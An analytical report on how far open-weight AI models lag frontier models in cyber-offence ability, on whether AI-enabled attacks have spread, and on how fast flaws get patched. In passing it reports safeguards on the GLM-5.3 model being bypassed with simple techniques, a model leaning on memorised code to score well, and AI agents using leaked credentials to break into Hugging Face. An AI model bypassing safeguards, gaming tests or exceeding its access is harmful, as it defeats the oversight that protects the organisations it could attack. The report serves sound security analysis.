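Any single estimate of the lag could easily be off by a couple of months, because two careful evaluators disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than they are overall. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of model capability, so they seem to be further behind in hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber.

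It isn't certain that the lag is shrinking, either. UK AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, and 4 to 7 months a year later. But the newer range is based on two models, and Barry's figure for a more recent model is at the top of that range.

The lag in months also gives little idea of how much weaker open-weight models are. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve four to seven months later, they can complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long. CAISI also found a wide gap on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far a model gets towards taking full control. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against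 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards off, so the versions on sale to the public would have refused some of this work.

An attacker can make up part of the difference by running a cheaper model more times. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four on that network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

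Well-defended targets will probably have a longer window than weak ones. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It never achieved full control on ExploitBench, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network, it typically stalled at step 17, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to one and gave it initial access.

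The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was monitoring it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had built in a route to the end. But a small utility's network may also be unmonitored. A month before the letter appeared, a model that anyone could download was already good enough to attack an organisation like that.

### The model due at the end of August

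OpenAI's president, Brockman, warned that another open-weight model "appears slated to be released at the end of August" and would probably make the threat grow much faster. His essay doesn't name the model, but DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies it as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. The release was therefore due on Friday 28 August, which is also the date implied by Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026). OpenAI published the letter the day before. The letter doesn't mention GLM-5.3, and the timing may be a coincidence, but Brockman had been expecting the release for more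 than a week.

*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, says that all the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploitation. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to write exploits had more than doubled, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two models came out about two months apart, so a defence plan made in June around GLM-5.2's abilities would have been badly out of date by September.

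Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Selected organisations had been using it since April through a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers thought that head start was over because models with similar capabilities had arrived (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview, not equal to it. If that comparison is correct, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview on this capability by 143 days, from 7 April to 28 August.

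Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is less alarming. It puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The evaluators used different tests, which may fully explain the disagreement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a rival's unrestricted model is dangerous, but here it also had to concede that its own restrictions had given defenders less than five months.

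Irregular, the testing company from the Anthropic and Meta incidents, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 moved between machines, built its own routes through the network and repaired its tools when they broke. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. The time between the two fits Barry's longer lag better than Anthropic's shorter one.

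Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code from training, which would make the planted flaws easier to spot. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models. But neither kind will have memorised the private software that runs a particular plant, so tests on open-source code may exaggerate how well they would find flaws there.

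### What does a restricted model add?

The window argument also assumes that the best models can do something for defenders that other models can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, found that this is clearly true of writing exploits but much less clear for finding flaws.

For exploits, Epoch's researchers combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which Epoch says partly explains why some people thought the two models were equally good. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*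 also calls the model "a step up", especially in multi-step attacks.

Models already did so well on the old benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities that no good one was left, so Epoch's researchers looked at what happened in practice. Serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations ran 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview reached them. This rise is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it looks, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them.

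The curl project's code, which programs all over the world use to transfer data, is among the most heavily checked there is, and its maintainers had already examined it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, one of which was a real but minor flaw. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also notes that researchers could find many of the same bugs without the restricted models, and that the security company Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

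Epoch found that the restricted model's advantage in discovery was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people hours of investigation. But Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* quotes Stenberg as saying that language models in general find bugs very well but are "not super good" at assessing how critical a problem is.

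On balance, Epoch's findings support the argument that defenders have a window. A defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it, but an attacker needs a working exploit to gain anything from it. Defenders can therefore start with the models already on sale, as Brockman did with the personal website, which reduces their access time in the formula to almost nothing. Attackers can also use these models to look for flaws, but restricted models are furthest ahead at developing exploits, so attackers have to wait for that capability or do without it.

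### Attackers who don't have to wait

The lag only protects defenders from attackers who depend on open-weight models. As Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using its commercial models to carry out much of an intrusion. By August 2026, four closed models available to the public had completed UK AISI's simulated network attack with their safeguards off, so an attacker who can get round those safeguards faces no lag.

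In tests by Anthropic's researchers, the techniques that worked so well on GLM-5.3 all failed against the safeguarded Claude models. A criminal who runs an open-weight model also has no provider monitoring them. Saxe thinks this privacy will change the criminal economy, because a small crew could then manage teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in. So defenders also have a window against attackers who use commercial models, but its length depends on how well the safeguards hold rather than on any release date.

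States are a bigger problem for the argument. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI attacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, but a year later described state-level actors using AI for semi-autonomous attacks. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models. A government with developers like these may be able to use a model before its public release. Z.ai and its testing partners had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before the public could download it. It is also not known what models a state might have that nobody plans to release.

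A utility that fears a foreign intelligence service therefore can't count on any particular number of months. But such services already had skilled people and secret exploits before these models existed. The new danger Brockman describes in his essay is that a "typical threat actor" will gain similar abilities. The lag is a reasonable measure of how much time defenders have against criminals who use what they can download.

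### Does the window close, or keep reopening?

OpenAI has called the window "narrowing" in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), "closing" in the title of its Defense Factory page, and "open now" at the end of Brockman's essay. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, each new frontier model would start another window of about five months, so none of these descriptions is quite right.

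Each set of flaws has its own window. Suppose a frontier model released in April can find a hundred flaws that earlier models missed. Defenders would have until about September to fix them. By then a newer frontier model may have exposed another fifty, with a deadline in the new year. OpenAI's chart of the window implies the same thing, because it shows the capabilities of frontier models, defenders and open-weight models all rising together. OpenAI's advice to build a permanent operation instead of holding one big clean-up also implies this.

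Under those conditions, the web company in the example finishes each round in 49 days and waits for the next. The chemical plant can install two rounds of fixes at a single maintenance stop, so its backlog need not keep growing. But on most days of the year it will be running software with flaws that attackers can find, so a reopening window helps organisations like it very little.

The window also doesn't reopen for all defenders at once. On 1 September, four days after GLM-5.3 was due, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would first give the full cyber capabilities of its next model, Astra, to a small group of testers, including the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure. Others would get them through Daybreak once OpenAI was confident that the model would help defenders without inviting too much misuse. Each week of that testing shortens the window for defenders outside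 the group, because the developers of open-weight models keep working in the meantime.

### Does AI favour defence in the long run?

Brockman is more hopeful about what comes after the window. He suggests that AI may shift the economics of cybersecurity "in ways that fundamentally advantage defenders", and that the internet could become safer than it has ever been. He gives two reasons. OpenAI has started training models to write "superhumanly secure code", aiming to eliminate whole classes of flaw from new software. Its models are also good at mathematical proof, which could make formal verification practical.

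Formal verification means proving that a program does what it should. Someone first states the requirement exactly, for example that no request without a valid password can reach the pump controls. A proof then shows that the code meets the requirement for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, so the malformed request in the water utility's login page could go unnoticed for a decade. Such proofs have been too laborious for most software. If a model can write them with little human effort, a defender could rule out a kind of attack altogether, even by a stronger model.

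The mathematical part of this is credible, since Gizmodo mentions that OpenAI solved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture earlier in 2026. For the security part, Brockman offers plans but no results, such as a rate of flaws in code that the new models write or a verified product that has withstood attack. The best indirect evidence is probably curl, where Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models of its time, found a single minor flaw after years of audits and several rounds of AI scanning. So it seems possible to find and fix most of the flaws that a given generation of models can detect. But curl is one project with unusually careful maintainers, and a later model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

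A proof also covers only the properties someone specified. It can show that a login page rejects every bad password, but it can't stop an intruder who has stolen a good one, and OpenAI's own agents used leaked credentials while breaking into Hugging Face. Many of the old weaknesses the letter lists, such as excessive permissions and unpatched systems, come from how organisations run their software rather than how programmers wrote it. Better code will also take years to reach places like the chemical plant, whose controllers may run programs that are decades old.

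## Have AI-enabled attacks spread as the letter predicted?

The letter's prediction has come true only in part so far. By early December 2026, a hundred days after OpenAI published the letter, researchers had recorded more than twice as many software flaws as in all of 2025. Attackers were using more of them, often within a day or two of a flaw being published. The evidence that attacks have become "far more widespread and sophisticated" is much weaker, and in most cases nobody has shown that AI was decisive.

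The signers give no figures, so readers have to decide what would confirm the prediction. Attacks could fairly be called "far more" widespread if break-ins or victims doubled within a year, counted the same way at both ends. They would be more "sophisticated" if ordinary criminals were doing what only spy agencies and rich gangs could do before, such as finding previously unknown software flaws themselves. Because attacks rise and fall for many reasons, including wars, there would also have to be evidence that AI did work the attackers couldn't have done themselves, or would have done much more slowly.

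The signers don't mention speed in their prediction, but much of the available evidence is about it. An attacker who needs one day instead of seven to exploit a newly published flaw will reach more organisations before they patch it, so faster attacks can lead to more successful ones. But attacks may also be faster only because the same attackers, with the same skills, are starting sooner.

### The year before the letter

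CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) is a useful baseline. It covers what the company's analysts saw on customers' systems from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so it leaves out organisations that can't afford CrowdStrike, which probably include most small water utilities. CrowdStrike signed the letter and sells the monitoring that its report recommends. In several of the case studies, CrowdStrike's software stops the intruder.

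CrowdStrike reports that, for flaws with a public proof of concept, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the proof of concept's release. The calculation excludes flaws that nobody exploited and flaws with no public exploit, so it doesn't show what share of all flaws attackers use. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between an exploit's publication and attackers starting to use it.

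React2Shell, a flaw in popular tools for building websites, became public together with its patch on 3 December 2025. Within 24 hours criminals and two groups linked to China were using it, and in four days CrowdStrike responded to suspected attacks on more than 80 victims. On 29 April 2026 a researcher published an exploit for CopyFail, a flaw in the Linux operating system. Just over 20 hours later, CrowdStrike found a group linked to Belarus using a lightly edited copy against a Ukrainian government body. About 94% of what CrowdStrike detected in the first day was people testing the exploit, so counting every alert as an attack would have overstated the number of attacks more than tenfold.

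Attackers needed no AI for either of these, since other people had already published the exploits. CrowdStrike (2026) says in its summary of the report that fast exploitation predates frontier models, though it expects those models to shorten the gap further. AI may have contributed to CopyFail at an earlier stage, because the researchers who discovered the flaw reportedly had its help.

CrowdStrike's count of intrusions supports the signers' case less. It rose by about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) warns that the two percentages aren't comparable, because earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard and this one adds automated attacks. Including automated attacks makes the small rise more notable, since AI's effect ought to appear there first. If CrowdStrike recounted the earlier year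 under the new rule, the combined total barely grew. If it didn't, the 4% includes the newly counted automated attacks, so hands-on intrusions grew by 4% at most. CrowdStrike says attackers are putting more effort into complex campaigns and less into crude mass attacks. That may be true, but CrowdStrike sells security and would probably have presented a large rise as bad news too.

Two other CrowdStrike figures are weaker evidence for the prediction than they seem. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89% in 2025. That figure covers attackers who use AI, so it can rise because more groups have adopted AI, whether or not it helped them much. According to the threat-hunting report, AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for investigators as people do. Many of those agents belong to customers and are doing ordinary work,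 which is why CrowdStrike complains that malicious activity has become harder to pick out.

### Water systems and industrial controllers

The signers name water treatment plants as being at risk, and attackers had already been disrupting American ones for weeks. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, as observing malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector in July 2026. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, says no federal agency had previously given a figure for this wave of attacks. The figure is less certain than SecureWorld's headline suggests, because "targeting" may include failed attempts and one utility can own several systems.

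The attacks still did damage. In an alert to the water sector, CISA said attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out and had cut controllers off from the network, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists flooding and a loss of pressure that can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. According to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026), the attackers disrupted equipment in more than 30 Minnesota communities, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. Some intelligence officials told reporters that they suspected Iran, but the federal government had not confirmed this by early August.

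Many of the controllers affected in the July attacks were connected straight to a cellular modem with no firewall, Paganini (2026) explains in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*. These programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The FBI noted that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in much the same way, so an attacker who got into one could get into the next the same way. This repeated installation mistake is enough to explain how the attacks spread so widely. AI could have helped the attackers sort through targets, but ordinary internet scanning services also find exposed controllers, and it is not known what role, if any, AI played.

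A second case is much clearer. On 19 August, eight days before the letter, five American agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which CISA lists as AA26-231A. They said attackers were aiming AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, at Siemens controllers in the United States, including those in factories, energy companies, water systems and chemical plants. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools of this kind.

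Attacking industrial equipment used to require someone who understood it, and far fewer people have that knowledge than know how to attack a website. The scripts used publicly available software and known weaknesses, so AI made an existing kind of attack easier rather than creating a new one. That is still close to what the signers fear. But the agencies assessed the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and did not say how many victims there were. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise distinguishes it from confirmed destructive attacks. So far, there is public evidence of AI use in this activity and of harm in the Minnesota case, but not of both in either one.

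### A doubled total and a steady share

A flaw reported in a published product normally gets an entry in a public list called CVE. On 13 November 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted 100,222 entries for the year. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). In late September, experts still expected about 96,000 by the end of December.

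*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help. So AI has changed the rate at which people discover flaws. Its effect on the rate of attacks depends on how many of the flaws attackers use, and VulnCheck says that share has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady 1.4% sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. If 1.4% had applied in both years, the number would have gone from about 670 to about 1,400. In fact the share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws that the company first saw attackers use that year, which is 1.8% of the 48,150 recorded. The rise is therefore smaller than a doubling, though still large:

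| Period | Flaws recorded | Share exploited | Newly exploited flaws | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | 1.8% | 884 | 74 |
| January to June 2026 | about 35,000 | 1.4% | 495 | 83 |
| 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | about 1.4% | about 1,400 | about 135 |
| 1 July to 13 November 2026 | about 65,000 | about 1.4% | about 900 | about 200 |

VulnCheck counted the 884 and the 495. The last two rows are calculated from the 1.4% share it gave in November, and they would put exploitation at well over twice the monthly rate of the first half of the year. That would be the signers' best statistical support, but only if the 1.4% was a new measurement. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gave the same share in July for the first half of the year. If the company was repeating that figure in November, the true number for the autumn could be much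 lower. The number could also rise later, because attackers have had little time to use flaws published in October and November.

The share is an odd measure because it divides the flaws VulnCheck first saw exploited in a period, however old they are, by the flaws that became public in that period. In a press release, VulnCheck (2026) said that only 47.7% of the 884 flaws had 2025 identifiers, which is about 420 flaws, or 0.9% of those recorded in 2025. The share can also fall simply because researchers with AI tools report thousands of obscure flaws that criminals don't want. It fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later.

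Attackers have also shown no particular preference for flaws found with AI. VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws it could identify as found with AI tools, or 1.3%, almost exactly the rate for flaws in general. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was, for the time being, doing more for vulnerability research than for exploitation.

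The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks. Attackers may use one flaw against a single embassy and another against ten thousand shops, but each flaw adds one to the total. An intruder who reaches a water controller through its modem and finds it has no password may add nothing to the total.

### What the autumn reports cover

Most of the evidence published since the letter describes the months before it. Google's main autumn report has data up to August, and Microsoft's annual report stops at the end of June. VulnCheck's November count is the main exception.

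Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 flaws that became public and were then used by attackers between January and August, against 127 in the whole of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The monthly average therefore rose by about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's growth figure as almost 100%, which would fit if Google compared the same eight months in both years. 2025 would then have had about 72 cases by the end of August and about 55 in the last four months, a higher monthly rate.

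Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's, partly because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have just started to use. The companies also disagree about the trend. VulnCheck's monthly count grew by 12% from 2025 to the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 (2026) wrote on its blog that newly exploited flaws "held roughly steady (40)" in the second quarter of 2026, while disclosures of serious flaws doubled to 8,539. In its press release about the same quarter, Rapid7 (2026) described exploited flaws as "jumping by up to 40%". The two statements may use different baselines, or someone may have turned a count of 40 into a percentage.

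Google's researchers attribute the increase it recorded to attackers' rapid use of high-risk flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Comparing a program before and after a patch shows roughly where the flaw was, but doing this by hand takes skill and patience. Google thinks it "possible" that attackers now find it easier to have AI make the comparison than to look for unknown flaws.

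In a February case, an AI research agent built by Hacktron AI found, without human direction, a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that controls remote access to company computers. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within seven days. The attackers may also have used AI, but that is a guess. The case does show how defensive research can give attackers flaws to exploit when customers are slow to patch.

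VulnCheck's timing figures fit Google's explanation. In 2024, attackers used 23.6% of exploited flaws on or before the day the public entry appeared. That share rose to 29% in 2025 and fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026* (2026). If criminals were using AI to find large numbers of secret flaws, the share should have risen in 2026. By this measure, attackers depend more on what researchers and vendors publish than they did a year earlier.

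Microsoft, another signer that sells security, went further than Google. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported that the company warned in October that attackers had gained the advantage over defenders by using AI for speed and scale. Microsoft said attackers now needed only minutes after breaking in to achieve their goals. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, adds that AI had begun to automate ransomware attacks. Microsoft (2026) was more careful in the report's introduction, writing that agents "are beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle".

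Attacks that take only minutes are also less new than they sound. In 2025, criminals who broke into one of the systems CrowdStrike monitors took 29 minutes on average to start moving to others, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's later report describes a gang that phones employees and tricks them into giving up their login details. In one incident, the gang went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Intrusions that began with such calls doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. An attacker with a valid login can be very quick without any AI, because there are few defences left to get past.

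### Did AI do it, and did it matter?

A victim's records show which commands an intruder ran and when, but rarely whether a person or a model wrote them. Investigators can infer that a model was involved when the attackers leave their code behind. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker the company had identified using a zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI". A criminal group had built the exploit to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and planned to use it on a large scale.

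Google based its belief that AI was involved on the style of the code. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the clues included a made-up severity score and tidy, textbook-style formatting. Criminals can quickly delete such traces, so investigators will tend to miss careful users of AI, which makes any count of AI-enabled attacks too low.

Providers can supply some of the missing evidence by watching for misuse of their own models. They can't do this for open-weight models, so the evidence could get worse as criminals switch to them.

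Other errors push the count up. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. Jonathan Peterson, one of the researchers, writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026) that fake AI-generated exploits now regularly appear after a major flaw becomes public. The team's most common reason for rejecting an entry is that it contains no exploit code. The number of exploits on code-sharing sites is therefore a poor measure of attackers' abilities, because many of them are worthless. Even when AI wrote a working tool, the attackers might have managed without it. The Siemens advisory is unusual in addressing this. The agencies say that AI cut the skill and time the work required.

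The evidence that attackers have become more capable is limited to a few cases like these. The criminals in Google's case had a secret flaw of their own, the kind of ability the signers warn about, but mistakes in implementing the exploit probably kept it from working properly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI could carry out a long intrusion, though no attacker had sent them. CrowdStrike found that what intruders do once inside remains "largely unchanged", so monitoring designed for human intruders should still catch many of those who use AI.

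CrowdStrike's next annual report should be a better test of the letter's prediction if the company keeps its new counting rule. It would cover July 2026 to June 2027, almost entirely after the release of the open-weight models that worried the signers, and would compare hands-on and automated attacks with a year counted the same way. A rise like the 4% in the last report would be hard to reconcile with the prediction that attacks would become "far more widespread".

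## Can defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Some defenders can keep up if they own the software. The signers' optimism depends on flaws being fixed, and OpenAI seems to have used AI to fix its own systems quickly. But volunteers who maintain open-source software are falling further behind, and ordinary companies were taking about three months to install a patch even before AI multiplied the number of patches.

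### One flaw's route through OpenAI

The most detailed public account of fast repair is OpenAI's description of its Defense Factory. The project grew out of an internal "code red" involving more than 250 people across over 100 service areas. OpenAI's situation is close to a best case because it owns the code, runs the servers, employs the engineers who can change both, and can use its best models without applying for access.

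An OpenAI agent reading the code of an internal billing service might find that anyone can see another customer's invoices by changing a number in a web address. (This flaw is invented, but the steps are OpenAI's.) OpenAI has agents start investigating the report straight away, while at most companies it would wait until somebody had time to read it.

When AI finds a flaw, two older scanning tools may already have reported it in different words, and three engineers could end up fixing it separately. OpenAI identified 37% of its findings as duplicates. Its agents were poor at spotting duplicates at first, so the company stopped sending findings to engineers until the agents improved.

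The next step is to confirm the flaw by exploiting it on a private copy of the billing service. The copy needs the same database, login system and settings as the original, and building such copies was a bottleneck. If the attack fails, the flaw may not exist, or someone may have set up the copy incorrectly. OpenAI started with a few services that it could run repeatedly. It reproduced 19.5% of findings this way and reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after this step.

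The problem then has to go to the team responsible for fixing it. Early in the project, people had to work out which team ran each service. OpenAI later gave its agents records of services and their owners, and 90.6% of the agents' assignments were accepted, leaving people to sort out the rest.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the patches. In this example, it would check that the web address no longer reveals other people's invoices and that customers can still open their own. People review any change with serious consequences.

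OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some patches its engineers had merged into the company's code were not yet running on every server. Agents now retest fixes and post a comment when one works. OpenAI doesn't yet let the agents reopen an issue automatically, because a failed retest may only mean the new version hasn't reached every server. OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of its fixes.

### The totals OpenAI doesn't give

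These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't publish the totals behind them. If its agents produced 10,000 findings, and each percentage applies to what the previous step left, removing duplicates would leave 6,300. OpenAI would reproduce about 1,230 of those, of which about ten would be false alarms, and it would later roll back six or seven of the fixes. If OpenAI instead calculated the 19.5% before removing duplicates, it would have reproduced 1,950. The real number of findings could be 1,000 or 100,000.

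OpenAI couldn't reproduce about 80% of the findings it tested, which matters more than the missing totals. Some were presumably false alarms, and others may have been real flaws in services that it couldn't yet copy properly. The 0.81% rate covers only findings that passed a demanding test. OpenAI gives no figure for the opposite mistake, a real flaw that the test failed to confirm.

The low rollback rate is good evidence that the patches rarely broke anything badly enough for engineers to withdraw them, but it doesn't show whether they fixed the flaws. The figure of 53 urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day is also less informative than it looks, because OpenAI was gathering existing findings into a shared backlog at the time and some of the 53 may have been old problems with known solutions. OpenAI doesn't say how many issues were open that morning or how many it closed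 on the second day.

It also gives no typical time from discovery to a confirmed fix, which defenders would need to work out whether they can finish repairs within the defenders' window. The closest evidence is an example in OpenAI's playbook. Ramp, a financial software company, fixed about 100 issues in its own code in six days, or about 17 a day. Agents found and patched the flaws, and people reviewed the changes.

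### Flaws in volunteers' software

Flaws in open-source software are harder to fix quickly, because the company that finds a flaw usually isn't the one that has to fix it. Anthropic shares its models with partners through Project Glasswing, but it also scans open-source programs itself and publishes the results in a ledger. By 2 November 2026, it had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

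Those figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which Patrick Garrity calls them "damning". But 217 is too low a count of the flaws fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws. Only 217 of those were marked "fixed" in the ledger.

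The trend also depends on the choice of count. VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's September figure as 421, so by that measure maintainers fixed 208 flaws in the same two months.

Even on the more generous count, fixes are falling further behind discoveries. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

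| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | about 23,000 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,560 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | about 2,140 | 4,458 |

The figure in the last row tripled in just over five months. In that time, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day.

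Recent reports account for only part of the delay in fixing flaws. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and about half of the 5,087 reports had gone out since early September. But Anthropic had already reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and three and a half months later it knew of 421 fixes in total. Even if all of those fixes were for flaws in this first batch, nearly three-quarters of the batch had no known fix after the 90 days had passed. Some of those reports will have been duplicates or bugs that the maintainers chose not to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes.

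Most of the 37,966 findings are still at Anthropic and have not been sent to maintainers. The company pays six outside security firms to check its models' findings, and they had reviewed 6,376, or 17%. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Other people may find the same flaw while it waits. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Two months later, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates.

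### What a report costs a maintainer

A maintainer who receives a report has to work out whether the code behaves as described, whether an attacker could reach that code, whether someone has already reported the problem, and whether the program was meant to protect against that kind of misuse. A false report can take as long to check as a real one. Many open-source maintainers do this unpaid, in their spare time.

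The models also tend to overstate how severe flaws are. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer with one free evening can't use the ratings to decide what to look at first if nearly everything is rated urgent.

In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, though they must sort through the results themselves. Poireault reports that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. This clears Anthropic's queue faster by moving much of the checking to maintainers, but some of them will prefer an unchecked report now to a checked one months later.

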